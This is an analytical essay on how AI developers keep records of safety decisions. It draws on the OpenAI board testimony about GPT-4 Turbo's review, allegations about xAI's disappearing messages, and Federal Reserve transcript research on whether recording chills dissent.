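Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he felt that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He used disappearing email because he worried the memo would leak, which he described as a generalized concern. He was trying to get evidence to the people who supervised Altman without Altman finding out, whereas Google's employees had turned chat history off with lawsuits in mind.

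Disappearing email gave Sutskever some protection, because an ordinary email could have stayed in several mailboxes for years, where an assistant or administrator might have come across it. Disappearing email offered less protection against a director who wanted to leak the memo, since anyone who can open a message can photograph it. And if every copy had expired and Altman had later denied that anyone had raised these concerns, Sutskever would have had only his word. A sealed copy with a lawyer for the independent directors would have kept the memo secret and preserved proof of it.

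The memo survived, and Musk's lawyers showed it to Sutskever as Exhibit 19. He had sent the board a similar memo about Brockman. When the lawyers asked whether a version of it still existed, he said that various lawyers had a copy, including his own. He did not remember how he had given it to them, and his lawyer stopped him from saying who else might have one. Evidence behind a major board decision could easily be lost when it is kept this way.

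It is unclear whether anyone would have broken a duty by letting the memos expire. Musk did not sue until 2024, but a board considering firing its chief executive might reasonably expect a dispute with that executive. By the early hours of 20 November, Altman was texting Murati about possible "crazy lawsuits against me". But Sutskever had sent the memo before the firing, when it would have been harder to say that anyone expected a lawsuit.

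### The dispute over reviewing GPT-4 Turbo

One section of Sutskever's memo had the heading "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". The DSB was OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board, an internal panel that reviewed new models before release, and Jason was Jason Kwon, the head of the company's legal department.

Jurors heard Murati's account in a video deposition on 6 May 2026. As Peters (2026) reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*, she accused Altman of falsely telling her that the legal department did not think a new model had to go through the safety board. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* reports that when a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she answered, "No." She had confirmed that what Kwon and Altman were saying was "not the same thing", and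 she called the difference a "misalignment". According to a brief summary by AI Directory, she made sure the model went through the board anyway.

Altman may have invented the legal advice, misunderstood it, or repeated a casual remark that Kwon later reconsidered. Any of these could explain the mismatch Murati described, although headlines said that Altman had lied. Murati's check with Kwon is decent evidence that Altman's statement was wrong, but weaker evidence that he knew it was wrong.

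Sutskever and McCauley made the same accusation, but they may not be independent sources. Sutskever got his information from Murati and never spoke to Kwon about it. McCauley had received Sutskever's memo before the firing, so her testimony may also trace back to Murati. When Eddy asked Sutskever whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board, he said he did not know. He also did not know whether Altman had supported or opposed a review. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said, though at the time he thought he did.

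Musk's lawyer Steven Molo went further than Murati, accusing Altman of releasing the model without a safety review and falsely telling others that it didn't need one, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. When Molo put this to David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct. Molo had asked him to assume these facts, so his answer isn't evidence that they are true. If Murati did send the model through review, Molo is wrong that it was released without one, but he could still be right that Altman falsely said it didn't need one.

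Two other disputes about GPT-4 are easy to confuse with this one. In the first, Microsoft released a version of GPT-4 in India before the safety board had reviewed it, which came up in testimony from Campbell, a former OpenAI employee. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* describes this release as one of the red flags that led to Altman's firing. The second dates from winter 2022, when Altman reportedly told the directors that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey.

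According to at least one news report of McCauley's testimony, Altman dismissed the need for a review before GPT-4 Turbo's "launch in India". This account probably combines two separate episodes, though either McCauley or the reporter could have made the mistake. A separate dated file for each release would have made the episodes much easier to tell apart.

### Replies from Altman and OpenAI

When Altman testified on 12 May, Molo began the cross-examination by asking, "Are you completely trustworthy?" Quartz (2026) reports that Altman first answered "I believe so" and then changed his answer to yes. He called his removal an "incredible betrayal" that surprised him, and said the board had explained little beyond claiming that he had been less than forthcoming. These answers did not address what Kwon had told him about GPT-4 Turbo.

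OpenAI's lawyers made their most effective reply on the review itself during Sutskever's deposition, when they showed how little of the memo he knew first-hand. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that the company also argued the lawsuit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor of xAI, Musk's AI company. xAI faces separate allegations about disappearing messages. Under questioning from OpenAI's side, Campbell agreed that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's.

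Musk's commercial interest is a good reason to distrust his lawyers' framing, but it has little bearing on whether Murati was right. She may have an interest of her own, since she now runs another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. But she testified under threat of perjury, as Dupré (2026) stresses in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*.

The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The suit was about OpenAI's nonprofit origins, so the verdict does not settle whether Altman told Murati the truth about a safety review.

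### Private texts and Brockman's journal

The trial also made public some of the texts that executives sent during the crisis. Murati and Altman exchanged 78 of them over 14 hours, starting on the evening of Sunday 19 November. At about 2:30 a.m. Altman asked whether things were going in a good or bad direction, and she replied, "Directionally very bad. Sam this is very bad." The exchange inspired many memes (Fortune, 2026).

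Another of her texts is more useful for reconstructing the board's decision. She told Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons" why he could not be chief executive. This suggests that they gave her a much fuller explanation than they gave the public, apparently aloud. The text is evidence that the conversation took place, but it doesn't include the reasons.

Murati's texts also make her harder to assess as a witness. Her screenshots had helped to remove Altman, yet over that weekend she told him she hoped Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, could "help undo this". Her signature came first on the employees' letter threatening to quit. Toner testified that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team how much her conversations with the directors had influenced the board. Her change of position matters because so much of the GPT-4 Turbo story depends on her,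 though she could think the firing was a mistake and still be truthful about what led to it.

She had put some of her complaints in writing before the crisis. In a document dated 30 September 2022, which she apparently shared with Altman, she objected to "constant panic" and shifting priorities and asked him to raise concerns with her directly. The document shows that she did not invent her frustrations after the firing. But she wrote it more than a year before the crisis and it concerns how Altman managed people, so it does not help establish what happened with the release of GPT-4 Turbo.

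Brockman's private journal received even more attention than the texts. He kept it during some of the key events in the case, which helped make him an important witness for Musk, according to Local News Matters. The entries raised at trial ran from 2015 to 2023. In one, written days after he told Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, he asked himself, "What will take me to $1B?" (Atkins, 2026, *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'*, Law360). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers cited the journal several times when she let the case go to trial, and Brockman had to read some of the most embarrassing entries aloud in court.

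OpenAI argued that Musk's lawyers had taken the entries out of context. That is a reasonable worry, because people use diaries to try out thoughts they may never act on. Brockman's question about $1 billion shows that he was thinking about his own wealth, but not why OpenAI later changed its structure.

Magistrate Judge Wang has since granted the plaintiffs' motion to compel production of the journal in separate copyright litigation against OpenAI, as the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World reports. Brockman had no duty to keep the journal, and a retention rule that covered only the company's messaging systems would not have applied to it. The best-known entries are about money and control, so the journal adds little to what outsiders know about the GPT-4 Turbo review.

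### What WilmerHale's review left in writing

After Altman's return, a special committee of the new board oversaw a review by the law firm WilmerHale. OpenAI said that the firm had interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. The board then expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman.

OpenAI published only a summary of WilmerHale's findings. The firm concluded that the old board had the discretion to fire Altman but that his conduct did not require it. It also found that the directors had not fired him over the safety or security of OpenAI's products, the company's finances, or how fast it was developing its technology. Fortune (2024) noted that the summary did not explain the "loss of trust" between Altman and the directors. Tech Brew, citing an investigation by *The New Yorker*, reports that the review never produced a written report.

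WilmerHale reviewed a large number of documents, but readers of OpenAI's summary cannot compare the conclusions with the evidence, as they can with the law firm report that Cruise filed with its regulator. A future director who wants to know how WilmerHale dealt with the GPT-4 Turbo accusation would have to go back to those documents or ask the people who did the work.

The summary is compatible with Murati's account. The directors could have been alarmed that Altman had misreported a safety requirement even if they did not believe GPT-4 Turbo itself was dangerous. Murati testified that her concerns were "completely management related". But management and safety concerns are hard to separate in a company that relies on internal review to decide which models are safe to release. If executives cannot trust the chief executive's word on whether a review is required, the problem also affects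 the next model, which may be more dangerous.

### What can be established about the release

The memo, the testimony and the reporting support some claims about the release of GPT-4 Turbo much better than others.

| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Before the firing, Sutskever told the independent directors that Altman had misreported Kwon's view | A document from the time, the memo |
| Murati supplied the screenshots in that section | Sutskever's testimony |
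| Altman told Murati that the legal department saw no need for a review | Murati's testimony, and the memo's second-hand account |
| Kwon's position was different | Murati's testimony about checking with him |
| Altman knew that his statement was wrong | An inference from Murati's testimony |
| The model went through the safety board | Murati's reported testimony, which Musk's lawyer disputed |
| The company's rules required a review | Unsettled by the testimony, since it depends on the rules and the legal advice |

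Only the first claim rests mainly on a document from 2023. The screenshots may strengthen the third and fourth claims, but a screenshot of Kwon's reply would not by itself prove what Altman had said to Murati.

Memory has already proved unreliable on a related matter, as two of the four directors who took part in the firing disagree about an important conversation that week. Sutskever testified that during the crisis the board discussed merging OpenAI with its rival Anthropic, that Toner had suggested the merger, and that the other directors were much more supportive of it than he was. Toner publicly denied arranging the call with Anthropic and disputed his recollection that the others were in favour, the Marketing AI Institute reports.

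Ordinary paperwork could settle most of the GPT-4 Turbo dispute. A dated entry in the safety board's log, naming the model version, would show whether the review took place before the release. If Kwon had sent Altman and Murati a short email saying whether the model needed a review and why, conflicting accounts of his advice would have been much less likely.

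## The claim that xAI ran on disappearing messages

OpenAI has also been the accuser in a dispute over lost messages. On 2 February 2026, it told a federal court in Fort Worth, Texas, that Elon Musk's AI company xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, was destroying evidence by using self-deleting messages to run its business.

xAI and the social media company X Corp. filed the case, *X Corp. v. Apple*, in August 2025. They claim that Apple's deal to build ChatGPT into the iPhone unfairly excluded Grok, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Order* (2026) of 22 January. OpenAI, a defendant alongside Apple, wants to know what xAI's executives told each other about Grok. A message in which an executive admitted that users preferred ChatGPT, or that the Apple deal had made no difference, would help OpenAI's defence.

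### The former finance chief's declaration

OpenAI's main evidence is a sworn declaration by xAI's former chief financial officer, who worked there from April 2025 until 25 July. In its brief, OpenAI (2026) quotes him calling disappearing messages "the default way to communicate within the company". He says John Hering, an xAI investor and friend of Musk, told him as soon as he was hired to follow this practice.

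The former finance chief said that senior leaders discussed business almost exclusively on Signal, and that he saw employees at all levels using it too. He and Musk wrote to each other about business only on Signal and XChat, X's own encrypted messaging service, and Musk set those messages to delete within a week. Musk later began directing staff to use XChat instead of Signal. The former finance chief said that every other company he had worked for in his 25-year career had used email much more.

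He also says executives set messages to disappear sooner when the information in them was more sensitive. He does not recall receiving a litigation hold, or anyone at xAI telling him to preserve anything, although Musk and xAI were already suing OpenAI in *Musk v. Altman*.

He now works for OpenAI, so he has an interest in helping its case, and he spent less than four months at xAI. But he gave his account under oath, and he could hardly be mistaken about some parts of it, such as which apps he used with Musk and how soon their messages vanished. He is a weaker witness about the company as a whole, because engineers may have done much of their work in other tools that a finance chief rarely opened.

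His account of Musk's motive is weaker still. He concluded from his dealings with Musk that Musk chose short timers "to ensure that communications were not preserved". Musk may have wanted to keep messages out of court, but someone worried about leaks to rivals or the press would choose the same settings. In its brief, OpenAI goes further, arguing that staff recognised the "litigation sensitivity" of particular messages. The passage it quotes from the declaration refers only to sensitive information, which could equally mean a fundraising target or someone's salary.

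Some of the other evidence in the brief does not depend on the declarant. Musk publicly recommended Signal in 2021 and promoted XChat's "vanishing messages" in June 2025. In 2022, a Delaware court hearing Twitter's lawsuit against Musk concluded that his custodians had probably let relevant Signal messages delete automatically. In September 2025, the court in *Musk v. Altman* wrote that "something has likely gone significantly wrong" with Musk's production of text messages. This evidence makes the declaration's claims about Musk more believable, but it is weak evidence about the rest of xAI's staff.

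The former finance chief says he discussed strategy, financial performance, operations, and how Grok compared with competitors in these messages. None of these is a safety decision. xAI made at least one major deployment decision while he was there, releasing Grok 4 in July 2025. If senior leaders did use Signal for almost everything, they probably discussed some of that release there too, though the passages OpenAI quotes don't mention it.

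### When xAI had to start keeping messages

Even if the whole declaration is accurate, xAI committed spoliation only if it lost relevant messages after its duty to preserve them began. OpenAI dates that duty from as early as 10 June 2024, when it and Apple announced their deal and Musk threatened to ban Apple devices from his companies. That date is hard to justify, because Musk was not threatening to sue. He did not publicly threaten "immediate legal action" until August 2025, more than two weeks after the finance chief left.

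OpenAI's better argument is that a company that files a lawsuit must have expected it for some time. With a one-week timer, the date when xAI began to expect the suit matters a good deal. If xAI began planning the suit on 10 July, it should have kept a message about Grok's market share that Musk sent on 20 July and that expired on 27 July. If it began planning on 1 August, the message expired before the duty to keep it arose.

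The brief also relies on the duty to preserve messages for *Musk v. Altman*, which was pending throughout. Like Google's legal holds, that duty covered only messages relevant to the case.

The declarant also left a month before xAI sued, so he has no first-hand knowledge of whether executives kept their timers on afterwards. Evidence from those months would matter most, because by then xAI plainly had a duty to preserve relevant messages.

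### What xAI has said

OpenAI has posted its brief on its website, so its account is much easier to find than xAI's. Some of xAI's position appears in OpenAI's description of how xAI answered its questions before the motion.

In November 2025 OpenAI asked xAI and X to admit that their executives and employees had used ephemeral messaging since June 2024 to discuss matters relevant to the lawsuit. The companies first objected that the request was irrelevant. On 31 December they added that they were not currently aware of any such communications, and denied the request on that basis.

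OpenAI responded that deleted messages are designed so that nobody will be aware of them later. This criticism is fair, because OpenAI had asked whether people used the apps, and xAI could have found out by asking them. The federal rules let a party claim not to know something only after a reasonable inquiry, and OpenAI says that xAI described none. But xAI had marked its answers confidential, so the public has only OpenAI's summary of them.

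X has said more about which of Musk's accounts it should have to search. It argued that he "is not a plaintiff in this action", that nobody was refusing to cooperate, and that OpenAI should subpoena Tesla and SpaceX for emails from those companies, according to MLex's *X Corp. defends objection to producing Musk messages in US antitrust suit* (2026). The argument concerns who controls the accounts and does not address whether any messages in them were automatically deleted.

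X has also complained about OpenAI, saying in April 2026 that it had "persistently evaded" requests for documents, according to Law360's *X Corp. et al v. Apple Inc. et al*. The court had already complained of "countless discovery disputes" when the case was less than five months old. In litigation this bitter, an accusation that the other side is hiding something is weak evidence by itself.

In its February motion, OpenAI said X and xAI had produced no emails, texts, Signal messages or XChats. By 29 May they had produced ten emails written by Musk and two of his text exchanges, but none of his Signal or XChat messages, according to MLex's *OpenAI says US judge should reject X's objection to producing Musk messages* (2026). Deletion would explain these low numbers, but so would slow or grudging production. At a hearing on 13 May, the companies said they were still working on producing XChats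 and text messages, which suggests some had survived.

### The court's orders so far

OpenAI asked the court to treat xAI's evasive answers as admissions and to order xAI's executives to either stop using ephemeral messaging for business or preserve every message. It also asked to gather evidence about the deletions quickly and to have a neutral forensic inspector investigate them. It did not ask for immediate dismissal of the lawsuit. The court could decide after the investigation whether to impose dismissal or another of Rule 37(e)'s severe penalties, such as an adverse inference.

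It is unclear whether the court has ruled on these requests. On 13 May, Magistrate Judge Hal Ray decided a later OpenAI motion about Musk's accounts and made no finding on deleted messages (US District Court for the Northern District of Texas, *Order*, 2026). He gave X and xAI until 3 June to produce relevant emails from Musk's Tesla and SpaceX accounts and to finish handing over XChats and texts. Apple World Today (2026) reports that Judge Mark Pittman upheld the order and refused to pause it.

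Ray reasoned that a company controls the other accounts an executive uses to conduct its business. Under this reasoning, a company cannot avoid producing a message merely because its chief executive sent it from an off-channel account. This does not help with an ephemeral message that has already expired.

*'Sauce For The Goose'* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that the court also ordered X to make 20 employees available for extra depositions. Their testimony could be the best available test of the declaration. If a dozen people from different teams described the same apps and timers under oath, it would matter much less that the first witness works for OpenAI.

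Constantin's *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed* (2026) reports that X and xAI dropped their claims against Apple in September 2026 without disclosing terms, but kept those against OpenAI. The judge refused OpenAI's request to see the settlement, according to AppleInsider's *OpenAI won't get to see terms of settlement between Apple and SpaceXAI* (2026). The claims against OpenAI were still going ahead at that point, so the accusation about xAI's messages could still affect the outcome.

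The lawsuit is unlikely to reveal much about how either company judges whether a model is safe. xAI asked the court to make OpenAI search the files of Jan Leike, who used to lead its work on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend). The court refused, which was sensible in an antitrust case. 9to5Mac reports that the court cited his "lack of involvement in the Apple AI implementation" and the date he left OpenAI.

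### Disappearing messages at two self-driving companies

OpenAI's brief cites *WeRide Corp. v. Kun Huang* (2020), which shows how badly disappearing messages can harm a company. WeRide, a self-driving car company, accused its former employee Huang and others of taking its trade secrets to a rival, AllRide. In March 2019 a federal court in California ordered the defendants to preserve evidence.

AllRide let its email system keep deleting old messages, wiped the computers of departing staff, and began using disappearing messages on DingTalk, a Chinese workplace app. The chief executive, in the words OpenAI quotes, had "introduced" the app and told staff they had "better" use it. The judge imposed terminating sanctions, which took away the defendants' right to contest the claims.

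The xAI declaration also describes leaders telling staff which app to use. But AllRide began using disappearing messages after WeRide had sued and a judge had ordered it to save evidence, and it also destroyed emails and computer files. xAI's alleged practice was already in place when the finance chief arrived, four months before xAI sued, which makes it harder to argue that xAI adopted disappearing messages to defeat this case. If xAI left the timers running once it planned to sue, however, a judge could infer intent from that, as Judge Donato did with Google.

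In *Waymo v. Uber*, the evidence about disappearing messages also came from a former employee. Waymo, a sister company of Google, accused Uber in 2017 of using self-driving technology that a departing engineer had taken. Late that year, a letter came to light that had been written on behalf of Richard Jacobs, who had worked in Uber's security department. It alleged that Uber's staff used Wickr, an app with disappearing messages, to keep evidence out of lawsuits. Uber had paid Jacobs to settle his own dispute with the company, and in court he distanced himself from parts of the letter.

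Judge William Alsup still postponed the trial so that Waymo could investigate the letter. He then allowed Waymo to tell the jury that Uber's use of Wickr might explain gaps in Waymo's evidence. Uber could reply that such apps have legitimate uses, and that Google's own employees used disappearing chats. The companies settled in February 2018, a few days into the trial, before the jury reached a verdict.

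Alsup's approach would suit the xAI dispute fairly well. A former employee with an interest in the outcome can give a court good reason to investigate, even if his word alone does not justify punishing the company.

### When the most sensitive messages disappear first

The former finance chief's claim about sensitive messages has worse implications for a decision record than his claim about Musk's one-week timer. Suppose an AI developer lets staff set each message's timer according to how sensitive the message is. The chief executive approves a release on 20 March, and on 24 March a complaint leads the company to stop all deletion. The messages in this example are invented.

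| Sent | Message | Timer | Status on 24 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | A manager circulates the test schedule | None | Kept |
| 9 March | A tester reports that the model passed its main safety tests | 30 days | Kept |
| 12 March | The tester says the model gave dangerous instructions in a repeat run | 7 days | Deleted on 19 March |
| 19 March | The safety lead asks the chief executive to delay the release | 1 day | Deleted on 20 March |
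| 20 March | The chief executive approves the release | 30 days | Kept |

An investigator would find a schedule, a passing result and an approval. All three messages are genuine, but together they suggest that nobody questioned the release.

A seven-day timer on every message would have deleted more of this exchange but left a more accurate record. Only the last two messages would have survived, and they show that the safety lead asked for a delay and the chief executive approved the release a day later.

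The same thing happens with larger collections. In a set of 100 messages about a release, 30 might raise objections. If only 10% of the objections survive but 90% of the other messages do, the investigator gets 3 objections among 66 messages, so the share of objections falls from 30% to less than 5%. If 10% of both kinds survive, the investigator gets 3 objections among 10 messages, which is still 30%.

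If objections made up a share *p* of the original messages and survive at rate *a*, while other messages survive at rate *b*, then objections make up *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*) of the surviving messages. In a discussion that contained both kinds of message, this share equals *p* only when *a* = *b*.

An investigator who knew both rates could correct for the bias. Dividing 3 by 0.1 and 63 by 0.9 gives the original 30 objections and 70 other messages. A company should therefore keep a record of its timer settings even if it lets the messages expire. But the correction fails if no objections survive, and it can recover only the number of objections, not their content.

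A large archive can make this kind of loss harder to notice, and it doesn't make up for the missing messages if they were the most candid ones.

Some sensitive messages would help the company, such as an exchange in which the chief executive takes an objection seriously and orders another test. Others contain material that few people should see, such as weapon-making instructions that a tester got from the model. Still, staff have more reason to treat an objection as sensitive than a routine status report, so the surviving messages will probably make a release look less disputed than it was.

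The finance chief was describing executives in particular. If executives use the shortest timers, an investigator may be able to learn what the testers knew but not whether anyone told the person who approved the release. If Cruise's leaders had used one-hour timers among themselves, the engineer's Slack post about the dragging might well have survived while the messages about what the chief executive knew disappeared by morning.

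## Does recording change what people say? Evidence from the Federal Reserve

If short timers remove objections first, a rule requiring companies to keep messages would prevent that. The main argument against such a rule is that people who know their company will keep their words may stop writing down their doubts, or stop raising them at all. The company would then have a complete archive, but the discussion in it would be poorer because people shared fewer doubts.

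### The case against keeping everything

An engineer who thinks a safety test was flawed often has only a vague suspicion at first. She might mention it in a chat that will be deleted by morning, but not in one that a lawyer could read in court years later. If she stays silent, the person approving the release never hears the warning, which is worse than an investigator being unable to find it later.

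She might phone a colleague instead. The Sedona Conference describes traders at a large financial firm who typed "LDL", for "let's discuss live", to move an email exchange to the phone and avoid leaving an incriminating trail. Or she might write a message listing every conceivable risk so that nobody can blame her later. A reader could not tell which risks actually worried her.

Most of the Sedona Conference's arguments for disappearing messages concern privacy and security. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, requires organisations to hold only the personal data they need, for only as long as they need it, and gives people a right to have their data deleted. Automatic deletion helps organisations meet these requirements. In 2019 Berlin's data protection authority fined the property company Deutsche Wohnen €14.5 million for failing to manage its old data effectively. The maximum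 fine under the GDPR is €20 million or 4% of global revenue, whichever is greater.

Staff chats mention illnesses, family troubles and complaints about the boss as well as work. This is a good reason against keeping all of them forever, but a much weaker one against keeping messages about a particular release for a fixed period, because under the law, how much data is necessary depends on why it is kept.

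One argument for deleting messages is security, since deleted messages can't be stolen. An AI developer's chat archive might gather in one place the details of how testers got past a model's safeguards. The Sedona Conference recommends that staff responding to a cyberattack use disappearing messages, since an intruder may be reading the company's email, and suggests that these messages make the team more open. But it offers no measurements to support this, and those staff are worried about an intruder, much as Sutskever was worried about leaks. A secure archive could address that worry without deleting anything.

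### How the Fed's transcripts came to light

The best evidence on candour comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. At full strength, 19 policymakers attend its meetings: seven governors from Washington and the presidents of the 12 regional Federal Reserve banks. All of them speak, but only 12 vote at any one meeting.

From the 1970s, staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes. Members believed the staff then erased the tapes. The staff did record over them, but first typed a nearly verbatim transcript and filed a copy. According to *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018), most members learned of the copies on or around 15 October 1993, while Congressman Henry Gonzalez was pressing the Fed to be more open. The Fed quickly agreed to publish the existing transcripts with a five-year delay. In February 1995,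 it formally extended the policy to future meetings, though members had expected this for some time.

Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chair, had warned Congress that the committee could not work well if members feared their half-formed ideas would soon become public. He predicted the record would turn into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

Before the discovery, members believed that the minutes would be kept but their exact words would not, much like people using a chat with a deletion timer. Afterwards they knew that outsiders would eventually read everything. Researchers can compare the two periods only because the staff had kept the earlier transcripts without telling the members. A company that starts saving its chats would usually have no record of its earlier messages. The comparison is also more reliable because the change came from outside pressure and surprised most members, so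 it was not the committee's response to a shift already under way in its discussions.

### Fewer spoken disagreements

Formal votes are a poor measure of disagreement on the committee, because members usually vote with the chair. *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) found that between 1970 and 2008, 22% of members' spoken recommendations differed from the final decision, but only 7% of formal votes were dissents.

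The first researchers to study the 1993 change, Meade and Stasavage (2008), therefore looked at what members said. In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, they modelled how members who care about their careers would behave in public and in private. They then used 72 meetings from 1989 to 1997 to compare how often members voiced disagreement with Greenspan's proposals before and after the change. Members voiced disagreement less often once they knew about the transcripts.

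Iaryczower and colleagues estimated the size of the fall in disagreement using 347 meetings from 1970 to 2008. They counted a disagreement whenever a member's preferred interest rate differed from the chair's by at least a quarter of a percentage point. Before the change, governors disagreed with the chair 29% of the time. Afterwards, the rate was about 10 percentage points lower, a fall of roughly a third. The regional presidents' rate fell by about 4 points.

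In a before-and-after comparison, a change in the economy can look like a change in candour. Inflation was much steadier under Greenspan than in the 1970s, so members had less to argue about. Iaryczower and colleagues adjusted for forecasts of inflation, growth and unemployment, but they acknowledge that the correction is imperfect. They also compared governors with presidents at the same meetings, where both groups faced the same economy. That comparison is more reliable, but it shows only that disagreement fell further among governors than among presidents. It does not measure how much publication reduced disagreement overall.

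### Better preparation and more conformity

Hansen and colleagues tested whether publication also had a benefit. A member who expects outsiders to judge her expertise has reason to study harder before a meeting and to avoid standing out during it.

The study used software to count words and sort them into topics. It followed the 19 members serving in October 1993, from four years before that date to four years after, and analysed two parts of each meeting separately. In the economic discussion, members present views they have spent weeks preparing. In the policy discussion, they respond to Greenspan's proposal, and these responses are harder to script.

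To separate the effect of publication from everything else that changed in those years, they compared newer members with veterans. Newer members have more of a reputation to build, so publication should affect them more. The comparison uses this equation:

*y*ᵢₜ = *α*ᵢ + *δ*ₜ + *ηE*ᵢₜ + *φ*(*T*ₜ × *E*ᵢₜ) + *ε*ᵢₜ

*y* is a measure such as the number of questions member *i* asked at meeting *t*. *E* is the member's years of experience in the Federal Reserve system, and *T* is 0 before November 1993 and 1 from then on. *α* accounts for each member's usual habits, *δ* accounts for anything that affected everyone at a meeting, such as a recession, and *ε* is the unexplained remainder. *η* is the effect of each year of experience before November 1993, and *φ*, the result of interest, is the change in that effect after members learned of the transcripts.

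For figures quoted in the economic discussion, *φ* was −0.21. A newer member therefore increased her use of figures by 20 × 0.21 = 4.2 more per meeting than a colleague with 20 more years of experience. That difference is about half the previous average.

The table gives the main results as percentages of the average before the change. "Newer members" means the extra change for someone with 20 fewer years of experience. "Unclear" means the estimate was not statistically significant.

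| Measure | Economic discussion, all members | Economic discussion, newer members | Policy discussion, all members | Policy discussion, newer members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | +10% (weak evidence) | Unclear | +30% | Unclear |
| Separate statements | Unclear | Unclear | −16% | −34% |
| Questions | Unclear | Unclear | −29% | −52% |
| Figures quoted | +53% | +48% | +45% | +78% |

Newer members also raised a wider range of topics in the economic discussion but a narrower range in the policy discussion. This pattern fits members preparing more thoroughly and then taking fewer risks in the debate. When Hansen and colleagues repeated the test as if the change had happened in October 1990, they found almost none of these effects.

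The Fed began lightly editing its transcripts after 1993, which may explain some of the average fall in short statements. The editing should affect the comparison between newer members and veterans less, provided the editors treated everyone alike.

The evidence on dissent is weaker than that on questions. Hansen and colleagues used the topics each member discussed to estimate how likely that member was to disagree with Greenspan. By this measure, newer members became about 3 percentage points more likely to agree with him, relative to veterans. But when the researchers used the same equation with Meade and Stasavage's record of spoken dissents, they found no significant effect.

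Hansen and colleagues also measured influence by checking whether the topics one member raised turned up later in what others said. Newer members gained influence after 1993, including with Greenspan. They conclude that the benefit of preparation was at least as large as the harm from conformity. That is plausible, but the measure tracks topics rather than the quality of ideas, and newer members might have scored higher by choosing topics that everyone was about to discuss anyway.

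Members might have moved the real debate out of the recorded meetings. Greenspan did visit governors individually in the week before a meeting. Those visits probably do not explain the findings, because there is no similar account of visits to the regional presidents, and most of the results grew stronger when Hansen and colleagues left the governors out. The transcripts cannot show whether members also began phoning each other more.

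### Whether the committee's advice improved

Less disagreement is harmful only if the missing objections were useful. Iaryczower and colleagues built a model of what members knew, what they wanted and how much they cared about their reputations, then estimated how often each would recommend the right policy. Publication improved members' recommendations on average, mainly because members suppressed their personal leanings towards high or low interest rates to look competent and unbiased. During booms, however, recommendations were better under secrecy.

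This is encouraging for supporters of record-keeping, but it depends on many assumptions about things nobody observed. The two teams also differ on who reacted most. Hansen and colleagues found stronger effects among regional presidents, whereas Iaryczower and colleagues found that disagreement fell more among governors, and that the typical governor cared more about reputation. Both could be right, since they measured different things, but it is hard to predict from their work which employees a retention rule would silence.

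Members' behaviour may also depend on who they expect to read the record. After the change, regional presidents' recommendations followed unemployment in their own districts more closely, perhaps because they had readers in those districts in mind. An engineer whose employer saves her chats would more likely be thinking of her manager or the company's lawyers.

### Publishing a record and keeping it confidential

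The Fed's members learned that staff had kept records of what they said at almost the same time as they learned that the public would read those records. The studies therefore cannot separate the effect of learning about the records from the effect of expecting publication. A retention rule could require AI developers to keep records without making them public.

| Situation | What speakers believe about their exact words | Who can read them |
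|---|---|---|
| Fed meetings before October 1993 | Staff will erase them | Nobody outside the Fed, as far as members knew |
| Fed meetings from November 1993 | Staff will keep them | Everyone, after five years |
| Chats under a confidential retention rule | The company will keep them | A few authorised people, unless a court or regulator demands them |

Confidentiality should reduce the pressure to conform but cannot remove it. Lawsuits made Murati's texts and Brockman's journal public, and staff at other AI companies will have noticed. An employer can also punish people more directly than newspaper readers can. A Fed governor's full term is 14 years, and Greenspan could not dismiss one for disagreeing with him, whereas a chief executive can usually dismiss an engineer.

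The Fed's members were also few, senior and publicly known, and even its newcomers were governors or bank presidents. They spoke in formal meetings, where prepared statements are normal. Engineers use chat to get work done, and they would find it slow to replace every message with a careful speech or a phone call. The closest match to the Fed's policy discussion is probably a launch review, where a few senior people respond to a proposal to release a model. A large fall in questions there would be worrying, because a question such as "Did we run this test with the tools switched on?" may do more good than a longer statement with more figures.

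The earlier cases offer mixed hints about whether recording changes what people say. Google employees asked colleagues to turn chat history off, which suggests that some people switch to unrecorded chat when they fear a lawsuit. But a senior lawyer at Cruise wrote openly about what regulators had missed, in a message that investigators later read. People often forget that their messages are archived, or are too busy to care.

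The Fed estimates can at least illustrate the stakes. Suppose staff would raise 30 objections to a release if every message vanished after a day. The person approving the release could hear all 30, but a later investigator would find none. If a retention rule led staff to withhold a third of their objections, roughly the fall among Fed governors, the approver would hear 20 and the investigator would find the same 20. If staff instead moved those ten objections to phone calls, the approver would still hear 30 and the investigator would find 20. The investigator is better off in both cases, but when staff withhold objections, the approver might never hear the one that would have stopped a bad release. The share lost at an AI developer could be larger or smaller than a third.

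Based on their results, Hansen and colleagues recommend publishing prepared statements but being wary of publishing free debate. In 2015, the Bank of England similarly committed to publish, after eight years, transcripts of the second day of its rate-setting meetings, when members read out prepared statements. It made no such commitment for the first day's open discussion. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be to publish a risk report and keep the messages behind it confidential.

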